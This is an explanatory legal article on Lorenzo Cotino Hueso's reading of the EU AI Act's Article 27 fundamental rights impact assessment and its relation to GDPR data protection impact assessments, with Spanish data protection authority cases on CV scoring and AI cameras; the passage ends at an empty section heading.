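# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso on fundamental rights impact assessments for AI systems

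## Cotino Hueso and the two assessments in EU law

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a study an organisation makes, before it starts using an AI system, of how the system could affect people's rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires some organisations to carry one out. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a similar study, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), for risky uses of personal data. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a Spanish constitutional lawyer who became president of Spain's data protection agency in 2025, reads the FRIA duty as an extension of the DPIA duty.

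Cotino has taught at the University of Valencia for some thirty years and has held a chair in constitutional law since 2017, according to the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD) in its appointment notice, *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso and Francisco Pérez Bes, appointed president and deputy* (2025). He was also a deputy judge in administrative cases from 2000 to 2019 and helped advise the Spanish administration on the AI Act. Much of his research concerns public bodies' use of algorithms. The projects behind his chapter in Casas Baamonde's edited volume *Derecho y tecnologías* (2025), on law and technology, include one on safeguards against automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination and another on AI in public administration. In 2024, he and Pere Simón Castellano coordinated a treatise on the AI Act, which Cotino Hueso describes as having 34 authors and eight parts, arranged by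 theme rather than by article. *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero* (BOE, 2025), a royal decree dated 25 February 2025 and published in the official gazette, made him president of the AEPD. The term is five years, and he was still signing resolutions as president on 16 February 2026 (AEPD, 2026).

Cotino discusses Article 27 in two paragraphs of the *Derecho y tecnologías* chapter. He signed the chapter as a Valencia professor, so it gives a scholar's view, not the agency's. He refers readers to two chapters of the treatise for detail, Chaveli Donet's on rights assessments and Simón's on risk management.

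### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Most of the relevant duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for purposes that aren't private. If a town council buys software that scores applications for a housing benefit, the software company is the provider and the council is the deployer. If the council had built the tool itself, it would be both.

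The law firm note *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, from William Fry, sets out two routes by which a system becomes high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone uses that Annex III lists under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The council's software falls under the fifth heading. According to the European Commission's guidance page *Essential Services*, point 5(a) covers deciding whether a person qualifies for essential public benefits and services.

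Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task or improve the result of completed human work. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Deployers of exempt systems do not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment.

### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR, which Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) reproduces with the Commission's proposed amendments highlighted, puts the DPIA on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. The duty arises when a type of processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly where it involves new technology. Three cases always count:

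- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place

National authorities add their own lists. The AEPD's list, published in 2019, calls for a DPIA when processing meets at least two of its criteria. Cotino, in Casas Baamonde, cites automated decision-making, profiling, large-scale use of data, the combining of databases, and new technology or new uses of established technology. He concludes that a DPIA is compulsory in almost every case where AI handles personal data. The council's software would already meet two criteria because it profiles applicants using new technology. His general claim is a little less secure because it depends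 on counting AI as new technology by default, which becomes harder to justify as AI becomes common in offices.

The controller must complete the assessment before processing begins, and must ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one. The assessment must include at least a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, an analysis of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, an analysis of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the measures planned against those risks. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes.

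These rules may change somewhat. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that include, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, measures to standardise aspects of DPIAs. That proposal is separate from the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

### What Article 27 requires

The FRIA has a narrower reach than its name suggests. Under the text in European Commission's *Article 27*, it concerns only high-risk systems of the Annex III kind, so AI that counts as high-risk merely because it is a safety component in a lift does not call for one. The Article also exempts systems for use in critical infrastructure, point 2 of Annex III, which covers such things as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. For the remaining Annex III systems, it binds these deployers:

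- bodies governed by public law
- private entities that provide public services
- any deployer, public or private, of a system under point 5(b) or 5(c) of Annex III, which means credit scoring of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance

Whether a private organisation must carry out a FRIA depends largely on what counts as a public service. Recital 96 of the Act gives education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. Outside those areas, and outside credit and insurance, a private company can use a high-risk system without a FRIA under Article 27. For example, software that screens job applicants is high-risk under the employment heading, but a supermarket chain can use it without the FRIA that a public hospital would have to carry out.

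The assessment has six compulsory elements:

- (a) a description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- (b) the period over which the deployer means to use the system, and how often
- (c) the categories of people and groups that this use is likely to affect
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, taking account of the information that the provider must supply under Article 13
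- (e) how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, following the instructions for use
- (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its complaint mechanisms

For the council, (a) would mean stating when the score appears in the handling of a claim and who sees it. Under (c) and (d), the council would have to consider its own applicants. Perhaps many of them have irregular incomes or speak little Spanish, and the software makes more mistakes about such people. The provider cannot know this about every town that buys the product, which is a fair reason for giving the deployer this duty as well as requiring the provider to manage risks.

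The deployer must carry out the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing impact assessment. The Article does not define "similar". A council that adopts a neighbouring town's assessment unchanged would have trouble satisfying element (c), which covers the people affected in the specific context. If the deployer considers during use that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date, it must update the information.

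Once the assessment is complete, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems in use, and sends it a filled-out template. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval. A deployer may be exempt from the notice under the circumstances in Article 46(1), where an authority allows a system into use without the normal conformity check for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the AI Act, must produce the template as a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, to simplify compliance for deployers.

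### Where Cotino's summary departs from the text

In his chapter in Casas Baamonde, Cotino writes that the assessment is compulsory only for high-risk systems that the public sector uses, systems that banks use to judge individuals' solvency, and systems that police, firefighters and medical services use in emergencies.

Cotino does not mention private entities that provide public services, companies that use AI to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, or the exception for critical infrastructure. These omissions matter because a health insurer, or a private clinic treating patients under a public contract, could read his sentence and conclude that it did not need to do a FRIA. The Article is a more reliable guide to who must carry one out.

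The emergency services are an addition, since Article 27 does not list them separately. The addition makes little practical difference, because most emergency services would have to carry out the assessment anyway. Police forces and fire brigades are ordinarily public bodies, and a private ambulance company working for the health service would probably count as a provider of public services.

A plausible cause is the version of the Act that Cotino used. His chapter follows the text that Parliament approved on 13 March 2024, which Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces, rather than the one published in the Official Journal that July. In the final Act, point 5(c) covers insurance and point 5(d) covers emergency calls and dispatch. If the March text had those two the other way round, "points 5 (b) and (c)" would refer to banks and emergency services, as in Cotino's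 list. This is conjecture, and it would not explain why his list omits private providers of public services.

His account of the content differs from Article 27(1) too. Cotino writes that the deployer must assess whether it needs the system at all, and must identify and mitigate the risks. Assessing need may well be good practice, but none of the article's six elements requires a deployer to consider whether a simpler tool, or no tool, would do. The DPIA does include a necessity test, and Cotino seems to have carried it across, which would fit with his view of how the two assessments are related. As for mitigation, element (f) concerns what happens if a risk materialises, which is not quite the same as reducing the risk beforehand.

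### The position in December 2026

Deployers are not yet legally required to carry out a FRIA. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed it through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

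The Omnibus sets two new dates for the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. Article 27 is in Section 3 and applies only to Annex III systems, so its date is 2 December 2027. Among commercial guides, Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template* has the correct date, but Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* gives August 2026 and describes the duty as unaffected by the Omnibus, which is wrong on the regulation's wording.

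Paragraph 4 of Article 27 now allows a deployer to cross-refer to its DPIA or copy parts of it into the FRIA, and paragraph 5 now requires the AI Office's template to accommodate this where relevant. Paragraphs 1 to 3, which contain the list of deployers, the six elements and the notice to the authority, have not changed since 2024. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* is an unofficial copy of the article that includes both amendments.

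The template was late even by the original timetable. Regulia's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a company blog post from before the Omnibus, complained that the AI Office had not published it. Aona, writing after the Omnibus passed, said the Office was still developing it. It is unclear whether the Office has finished since then. Deployers can write an assessment without the template, because the Article lists the six elements, but they cannot notify the authority in the form that paragraph 3 prescribes.

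For some deployers, the softer rules for systems already on the market will matter more than the new December 2027 date. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the Omnibus, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before that date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring system from 2026 for years without a FRIA. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model if one unit was sold before the date, and that seems to include units that a new customer first uses after December 2027. However, deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change, so a council that buys benefits software today has until then.

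## Why Cotino wants rights assessed before a system is used

Cotino's argument starts from AI's effects on groups, communities and the structure of democratic societies, as well as on individuals. Lawyers usually treat a fundamental right as belonging to one person, who can go to court when the state, or sometimes a company, interferes with it. In *Encuesta*, a journal survey he answered in December 2024, Cotino Hueso (2025) calls this view a legacy of Roman law and finds it insufficient because of AI's wider effects.

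His example is software that helps run public health care, transport or education. Suppose a regional government uses a model to decide which villages keep their clinic. The model may work on anonymous figures, and no villager receives a refusal to appeal against. But a mostly elderly village could lose its doctor because the model undercounts patients who never book online. In Casas Baamonde, Cotino borrows L. Jaume Palasí's comparison with environmental damage, which is also hard to see properly when a court looks at one person at a time. He also adapts a suggestion about due process from the legal scholar Danielle Citron, and wants lawyers to weigh both the individual case and the mass effect of an algorithm that runs day after day.

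Some harm falls on identifiable people who do not notice it. Since 2009 Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi, a protocol that estimates the risk of reoffending and informs decisions on leave and parole. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a 2025 report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, Russo Botero and Scott write that the authorities did not tell inmates about the assessment or its consequences. Outside audits with limited samples found that the system tended to overestimate the risk. An inmate sees at most one score, and the error is visible only across many. This supports Cotino's point about individual complaints. However, an assessment in 2009 might not have caught the error, since the auditors needed data from the system in use.

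Collective lawsuits are another possible answer. Cotino notes in Casas Baamonde that a 2020 EU directive strengthened them, extended them to data protection and let claimants win without proving intent or negligence. He welcomes them, but they come only after the damage has been done and someone has discovered it. In the survey he asks for prevention, safeguards for collective interests, and authorities with powers to investigate and punish, so impact assessments are only part of what he wants.

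### The state's duty to make rights effective

The constitutional basis for acting earlier is the "objective dimension" of fundamental rights, a doctrine in German and Spanish law. Cotino traces it to the German Constitutional Court's Lüth judgment of 1958, and Spain's Constitutional Court first recognised it in 1981. Under this doctrine, a right is both a claim that its holder can bring and a norm that binds legislators, officials and judges in all their work. They must often take active steps to make the right effective even if nobody has complained. For example, if a benefits office turns a woman down because of her origin, she can sue, but parliament and the office must also organise the benefit so that such refusals are unlikely.

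In Casas Baamonde, Cotino uses this doctrine to justify rules for private technology companies, collective lawsuits, new supervisory bodies and the protection of future generations. He also uses it to justify public support for AI, since he thinks the state has a constitutional duty to promote technological progress. Because the doctrine supports so many measures, it cannot settle which one the state should choose. It gives legislators a reason to act before anyone is hurt, but they could do that through bans, licences or inspections as well as impact assessments.

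Cotino Hueso is wary of the popular idea of declaring new rights. In his view, the digital rights listed in Spain's Organic Law 3/2018 have had no practical effect. He does not rule out new constitutional rights, but he would first adapt existing ones through legislation and case law, and give authorities the money and powers to enforce them.

### Prevention and the double projection of data protection

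Cotino turns to impact assessments because EU law already had a model for them, which he sums up with the proverb "más vale prevenir que curar" (prevention is better than cure). Under this model, an organisation builds legal requirements into a system while designing it, keeps records and can show a supervisory authority what it did. Environmental law works this way, as do the gender impact studies that Spain requires for draft legislation. The GDPR applied the model to personal data through records of processing, data protection by design and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

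In Casas Baamonde, Cotino says that the GDPR's preventive model affects AI in two ways, which he calls a "double projection". First, the GDPR applies directly whenever an AI system handles personal data, so the organisation using the system must take preventive steps, usually including a data protection impact assessment. Second, the model influenced the AI Act, which extends prevention to high-risk systems whether or not they handle personal data. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to run a risk management system that covers fundamental rights, and the fundamental rights impact assessment is the counterpart for deployers.

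The first projection has gaps, and Cotino warns in the survey against using data protection law as a "comodín", a wild card for every new technology. The GDPR expects a controller to fix the purpose of processing in advance and use as little data as possible, but AI developers want large amounts of data, and their algorithms keep finding correlations that suggest new uses for it. An algorithm can also group people by affinities they don't know they share, and in 2020 the AEPD suggested that such groups lack legal protection. Cotino disagreed in part because he thinks data protection law applies once the grouping affects a specific person. Even then, the law might not cover the villagers whose clinic was closed.

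The second projection describes Article 27 fairly but the AI Act only partly, because the Act also derives from product safety law, as Cotino acknowledges. Gill-Pedro (2025) stresses this origin in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, where he reads the provider's duties as serving mainly the free movement of AI products within the EU. The Commission's proposal did not include the FRIA. Parliament added it for all deployers of high-risk systems, and negotiators then limited it mostly to public bodies and public services. Cotino argues more from the spread of the preventive model through EU law than from evidence that DPIAs have reduced harm.

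He finds the same model in the convention on AI adopted in May 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members beyond the EU. His chapter cites a draft from that March. Under its risk provisions, states must take measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must account for how severe, lasting and reversible the harm could be, and include testing before first use where appropriate. States must also provide for a moratorium or a ban where a risk is incompatible with those values. Unlike Article 27, these provisions are not limited to high-risk systems.

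Cotino seems to have become less enthusiastic about the convention. In the chapter, he credits it with an almost constitutional role in the legal systems of states that join. By December 2024, he thought its value was perhaps more symbolic than legal, and took the quick signatures of Israel and the United States as a sign of this.

### What he proposed and praised in Spain

Cotino contributed to the Digital Rights Charter, a non-binding statement that the Spanish government adopted in July 2021, through its internal group of experts and in the public consultation. With DAIA, a network of specialists, he proposed a clause headed "Garantías de impacto social" (social impact guarantees), which *La Carta de Derechos Digitales* reproduces in full. It covers automated or intelligent systems that use anonymised or non-personal data and inform important political decisions about money, staff or services.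 The government would at least have to disclose that it uses such a system, what data go into it, how it works and how the results are evaluated. The civil society groups most concerned would take part through public hearings and similar procedures. The clause also provides for rules on social impact studies where appropriate.

This clause would cover the clinic model, which a data protection impact assessment does not cover if the data are truly anonymous. Cotino presents the clause only as a proposal and does not identify any part of the final Charter that adopted it.

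The Charter calls for assessing the impact on digital rights when designing algorithms for automated or semi-automated public decisions. Cotino's later texts number this clause XVIII.7, but it is XVIII.4 in his 2022 commentary, where he praises it for covering all digital rights instead of data protection alone. The word "semi-automated" also matters because, according to him, most systems now in use alert officials or propose a decision that a person then completes. A rule for fully automated decisions would not cover them.

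Binding law has gone less far. Article 23.1 of Law 15/2022, Spain's general law on equal treatment, provides for promoting impact assessments that look for discriminatory bias. Cotino says it does this "con cierta suavidad" (rather mildly). A duty to promote assessments does not oblige any particular office to carry one out, and bias is only one way a system can affect rights.

Article 27 is stronger than any of these because it will bind deployers and it specifies what the assessment must contain. It also applies to some private companies, such as banks and insurers, whereas the Charter's clause concerns public administration. But it covers fewer public uses. For example, software that sorts appeals against parking fines would fall under the Charter's clause but probably not under Annex III.

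The clinic model would probably not require a FRIA either, because Annex III mostly lists systems used to assess individuals. A deployer who must carry out a FRIA has to consider affected groups, but a system that harms only groups may never trigger that duty. One exception is AI meant to influence elections, which Cotino Hueso mentions as high-risk. Even then, a private campaign firm that provides no public service would not have to carry out a FRIA. Article 27 therefore does not cover some of the harm that Cotino's argument starts from.

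### Assessing more than Article 27 demands

Public authorities may be able to fill part of this gap themselves. Gill-Pedro argues that the AI Act fully defines providers' duties, so a member state can hardly demand more of them, but that Article 27 sets only a minimum for deployers. The Act does not oblige public bodies to use AI, so they may reject a system, and they may assess more than the Act requires before deciding.

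Gill-Pedro gives the example of a local authority considering an AI spam filter. Such filters carry minimal risk under the Act and require no FRIA, but this one could hide messages sent by people who are suicidal or mentally ill. He thinks the authority may carry out a FRIA anyway. In another example, a planning authority extends a compulsory FRIA to the businesses that apply for permission, although Article 27 covers only risks to natural persons.

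Recital 1 of the Act seems to be an obstacle, since it says the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI unless the Act allows it. Gill-Pedro answers with the 1993 *Keck* judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that national rules on how traders sell goods do not restrict free movement if they affect domestic and imported goods equally. He likens an authority's decision about using AI to such a rule, and adds that the authority is in effect a customer, free not to buy. His argument would not protect a complete ban, discrimination against foreign suppliers or a coordinated effort to shield a national market.

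This is one scholar's reading, and courts have not tested it on Article 27, which does not yet apply. It looks most secure where a public body decides about its own systems. A national law requiring more of every private deployer would be closer to the restrictions in recital 1. But if Gill-Pedro is right, a Spanish ministry could follow the Charter's clause now, or commission the social impact studies Cotino proposed, without breaching EU law.

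### Hearing the people affected

In his commentary on the Charter, Cotino asks for affected groups to take part in assessments. He points to model rules from the European Law Institute, which provide for public consultation on an administration's AI systems.

Article 27 does not require consultation, as none of its six elements mentions it. The closest provision is recital 96, quoted by Gill-Pedro, under which deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. A recital helps to interpret the law but creates no duty, and "could" would be weak even in an article. A council could therefore complete its FRIA on benefits software without speaking to any claimants.

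The draft Council of Europe convention that Cotino cites goes further, requiring risk measures to consider the perspective of everyone concerned, including anyone whose rights the system might affect. However, the convention addresses states, and Russo Botero and Scott expect the AI Act to implement it within the EU, which would leave deployers with the optional wording of recital 96.

Their report for CECU, which draws on published work and interviews with ten experts, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. They fear that deployers will treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and make these demands:

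- People from outside the deployer's organisation, including affected groups and experts on rights, should take part.
- The discussion should follow the circumstances of the particular use, and a closed questionnaire should not replace it.
- The deployer should respond to the concerns that participants raise and give reasons for its decisions.
- Stopping or refusing deployment should always remain possible.
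- Authorities should be able to step in before harm occurs, and people should have a way to challenge the result.
- Public participation should have funding.

The demand about refusing deployment responds to a weakness in Article 27. Rights organisations cited by Russo Botero and Scott complain that the Article does not expressly oblige deployers to judge whether a risk is acceptable or to prevent it. Consultation would do little for claimants if the council had already signed the contract and only wanted to know how to handle complaints.

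CECU's list is more detailed than anything Cotino says about participation when he discusses Article 27. He makes his proposals on hearings in his work on the Charter, and he doesn't mention consultation in his short account of the FRIA.

### An assessment does not replace a law

Cotino stresses that assessing a use does not make it lawful. He cites recital 63 of the AI Act, under which classifying a system as high-risk does not indicate that its use is legal under other EU or national law. The Act also does not provide a legal basis unless it specifically states otherwise. If the Spanish Constitution or the GDPR requires a law to authorise a system that restricts rights, parliament or the EU legislature still has to pass one, with safeguards for that particular use. A careful FRIA would therefore not settle whether any law allows the council to score applicants.

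His main example is SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against the legislation behind it. In Casas Baamonde, Cotino says the court found the safeguards unconstitutional even though they were extensive. Russo Botero and Scott describe the ruling more exactly as a finding that SyRI did not comply with the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. On either account, an internal assessment could have identified the government's problem but not fixed it.

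According to Cotino, courts in Germany, France, Slovakia and Wales have also stopped automated systems because the law behind them was inadequate. He considers Spain exposed to similar rulings because its tax agency, social security treasury and labour inspectorate process data on a large scale, under rules that he says offer far weaker safeguards than some that foreign courts have struck down.

Cotino still thinks good legislation would let the state use AI legitimately against fraud or in health care. He criticises the German Constitutional Court for a 2023 judgment on crime prevention, which set standards he finds excessive and ruled out AI there without much justification. He also thinks the AI Act's technical safeguards can count towards those that an authorising law must contain, so the preventive work would not be wasted.

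### The cost in paperwork

The other limit is the practical burden of compliance. In the survey, Cotino Hueso reports that many companies fear the Act's technical and documentation requirements will discourage investment in European AI. He accepts that innovation could suffer, and mentions registration, conformity assessments, technical audits and the "densa burocracia" (dense bureaucracy) that may grow around them. He gives no figures, and most of these burdens fall more on providers than on the deployers who must carry out a FRIA. He still calls the Act a notable advance.

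The worry is still a problem for Cotino's own proposals, because hearings and social impact studies take time and staff. A small council might need longer to consult its residents than to buy the software. Cotino holds that the state must both promote AI and protect people from it, but he does not say how much delay he would accept for a better assessment.

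## How the data protection assessment and the Article 27 assessment fit together

Some of the paperwork for the two assessments overlaps. In Casas Baamonde, Cotino writes that a system that needs a FRIA will probably need a DPIA too. He recommends that the people responsible for each assessment work together, though the law does not require it. He does not explain how they should divide the work, so that detail has to come from the legislation and other authors.

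### Which systems need both

Cotino's prediction follows from his view that nearly all AI involving personal data needs a DPIA under the AEPD's two-criteria rule. AI will usually meet the criterion on new technology, so it needs to meet only one more. As he quotes it, the new technology criterion also covers established technology that an organisation uses on a new scale, for a new purpose or in combination with other technology.

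Some office tools will not meet a second criterion. If a firm uses AI to transcribe a weekly meeting of six employees, it processes personal data with new technology but doesn't profile anyone or make decisions about them, so it may not need a DPIA.

The prediction is more likely to be right for systems that need a FRIA, because most uses in Annex III involve judging individuals, which usually means profiling them. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión reviewed the annex's 25 types of system in *RGPD vs. RIA* (2024) and concluded that all of them could process personal data. They were law students on a placement at the Catalan data protection authority, which published their report without adopting its opinions. There may be a few exceptions, such as a court research tool that works only on statutes and anonymised judgments.

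An AI system that requires a DPIA does not always require a FRIA. A supermarket that uses AI to profile its loyalty-card holders will usually need a DPIA, but it does not need a FRIA because Annex III does not cover that kind of marketing.

When both assessments are required, they draw on the same facts. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión point out that a deployer must use the provider's information under Article 13 of the AI Act when it carries out a DPIA. Element (d) of the FRIA relies on that information too. If the supplier of the council's benefits software has measured how often the software misjudges people with irregular incomes, the council needs that figure for both assessments and should only have to ask for it once.

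### How the two differ

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2018 | 2 December 2027 |
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | First use of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure |
| Who carries it out | The controller, public or private | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems |
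| Rights covered | All rights and freedoms, as far as the processing of personal data puts them at risk | All fundamental rights, with or without personal data |
| People covered | Mainly those whose data the controller processes | All people and groups that the use is likely to affect |
| Test of necessity | Yes | No |
| Supervisor | Data protection authority, which the controller consults if a high risk remains | Market surveillance authority, which the deployer normally notifies of the result |

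The controller and the deployer are usually, but not always, the same organisation. A regional health service might decide which patient data a system uses and why, while a private hospital uses the system under its own authority. Cotino's advice matters most then, because the hospital cannot judge the risks to its patients without knowing what the health service put into the data.

The same authority may also supervise both assessments. Cotino expects AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, to oversee most of the AI Act, with the AEPD or the governing council of the judiciary responsible for areas such as policing and the courts. In those areas, the AEPD could handle both assessments of one system.

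### What a DPIA can supply

Until July 2026, Article 27(4) provided that the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) would "complement" a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that already met some of Article 27's obligations. The paragraph as amended by the European Parliament and Council instead allows the FRIA to cross-refer to the DPIA or copy from it, but only for obligations that the DPIA already meets. The same applies to impact assessments under Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for policing and criminal justice.

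For the council with the benefits software, the DPIA would supply much of element (a), since both assessments describe how the council uses the system. It would also cover part of (c) and (d), because it should identify the applicants and how profiling could harm them, but it might not mention people who never apply because they distrust the software. The council would probably have to write most of (b), (e) and (f) separately, since Article 35 of the GDPR does not specifically require it to state how often it will use the system, who will oversee the system or how people can complain.

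The council can keep both assessments in one document, but it still has two duties. Article 27(4) presupposes that the deployer is carrying out a FRIA, and the council must still notify the market surveillance authority of the result. A FRIA does not replace a DPIA either, because under Article 2(7), as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from provisions on bias detection and controlled testing schemes. A complete FRIA would therefore not excuse a missing necessity test or a failure to consult the AEPD about a high remaining risk.

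EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society organisations, accepts cross-references to the DPIA where it deals with the same issue, but the signatories fear that deployers will simply assert that the DPIA covers everything. They argue that a good DPIA should look at all fundamental rights. They also say that most controllers concentrate on data security, but give no figures for this. One of the nine, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), had recommended cross-references in its own guide to FRIAs. In its *AI Omnibus*, ECNL recalls that DPIAs might have replaced FRIAs altogether during the negotiations, and welcomes the final text because deployers must still assess the impact on rights.

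If the AI Office's template has a separate question for each of the six elements, a general reference to the DPIA will be easy to spot. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor have been less specific. According to Mondaq, in January 2026 they supported the aim of the Omnibus proposal on condition that it did not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

### What a DPIA misses

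Karathanasis, in *The FRIA in EU AI Act*, argues that the FRIA is broader than the DPIA because it covers systems that use no personal data and concerns "interferences" with rights as well as measurable damage. For example, a camera network might discourage people from joining a protest even if nobody loses money or has their data leaked.

The first difference is clear from the law, but the second is harder to find there. Article 27 refers to risks of harm, and the AI Act defines risk by how likely and how severe a harm is. The GDPR refers to risks to rights and freedoms, without limiting them to measurable damage. A careful DPIA could therefore cover the discouraged protesters if the cameras would have recorded them. Under the amended Article, the deployer "may" include the new cross-references, although Karathanasis describes them as mandatory.

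Cotino's practical objections are stronger. He writes that many organisations lack the expertise to assess rights other than data protection and non-discrimination, and that there is no agreed method for measuring effects across all fundamental rights. The cooperation he recommends would help only if someone involved had that expertise. In a small council, the data protection officer might well write both assessments.

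### A company that scores CVs

Under Cotino's presidency, the AEPD has issued warnings about AI systems that organisations planned to use but had not yet started using. The AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis* (2026) summarises one such warning, to a company that wanted to use AI in recruitment and internal moves. The tool would analyse CVs, score candidates and possibly rank them. The company had already announced the tool to its staff.

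The agency told the company to adopt suitable technical and organisational measures and to evaluate the risks to candidates and employees. If the processing could create a high risk, the company would have to complete a DPIA first. It would also have to explain clearly how it uses people's data and what part the tool plays in judging them.

A DPIA is almost certainly required, although the agency left the question open. The tool uses new technology to profile people, which meets two criteria on the 2019 list. It probably also falls under the GDPR provision that makes a DPIA compulsory for systematic automated evaluation that leads to serious decisions.

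That duty would still apply if a recruiter were involved, because Article 35 also covers partly automated decisions. The recruiter's involvement matters more under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In Casas Baamonde, Cotino reads the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 as extending Article 22 to decisions that a person appears to make but that are automated in substance. Recruiters who always follow the ranking may be making such decisions.

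A FRIA is probably not due, even after December 2027. The tool is high-risk, and because it profiles people, the company cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). But Article 27 does not bind an ordinary private employer. That would change if the company ran, say, a hospital for the public health service. As worded, Article 27 applies based on who the deployer is, so it would seem to cover the hospital's hiring software as well as its medical systems.

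Candidates for a job at an ordinary private company would still have some protection. The DPIA should cover discrimination, because a DPIA concerns risks to all rights and freedoms. The AI Act also requires the employer to tell affected workers and their representatives about the system. But the employer would not have to notify any authority of a FRIA or describe a complaint mechanism in one. If its DPIA dealt only with data security, the employer might never examine whether the tool gives lower scores to older applicants or women returning from parental leave.

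### Two councils with AI cameras

On 6 October 2026, the AEPD (2026) announced warnings to two town councils that were planning video surveillance with AI. One project included facial detection or recognition. The other could detect people and vehicles and search for someone by clothing, hair, sex or age group, including from a photograph.

The agency did not treat the technology as unlawful in itself. It told the councils that a technology's availability does not justify using it, and that they needed a specific purpose and an analysis of necessity and proportionality. They also had to consider data protection when buying, selecting and configuring the cameras.

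Both councils will need a DPIA if the cameras cover much of the town, because the GDPR requires one for large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place. If the local police run the cameras to prevent crime, the rules that implement Directive 2016/680 may apply instead.

As public bodies, the councils are within Article 27, so whether they need a FRIA depends on what the software does:

- **Detecting faces, people or vehicles.** Noticing that there is a face in the picture does not identify anyone. This function alone would probably not require a FRIA.
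- **Recognising faces.** Software that compares faces on the street with a database to find out who people are is a remote biometric identification system. That makes it high-risk, so a FRIA would be due. Article 5 of the AI Act also bans the police from doing this in public in real time, apart from narrow exceptions.
- **Searching by appearance.** A search for a red coat is unlikely to count as biometric. Sorting people by sex or age group from their physical features probably does, because Annex III covers biometric systems that categorise people by sensitive or protected characteristics.
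- **Searching from a photograph.** This might amount to identification if the software matches faces or bodies. It is less clear whether the council's own footage would count as the reference database that the Act's definition mentions.

A council may not be able to avoid the FRIA by switching off face recognition. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions and sales material, so the product could remain high-risk with the function disabled.

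The agency mainly demands an analysis of necessity and proportionality, which comes from data protection law and has no equivalent among the six elements of Article 27. A FRIA would add other questions, such as what happens to people who avoid a square because of the cameras and so never appear in the footage. The councils would need both assessments to cover the whole problem.

For now, the AEPD can demand only the DPIA. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión note that the GDPR never required controllers to publish a DPIA, but once the FRIA duty applies, public bodies will have to enter summaries of both assessments in a public EU database. Biometric systems for law enforcement are an exception, so residents might not see even a summary of the assessments for police cameras.

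### One form for both

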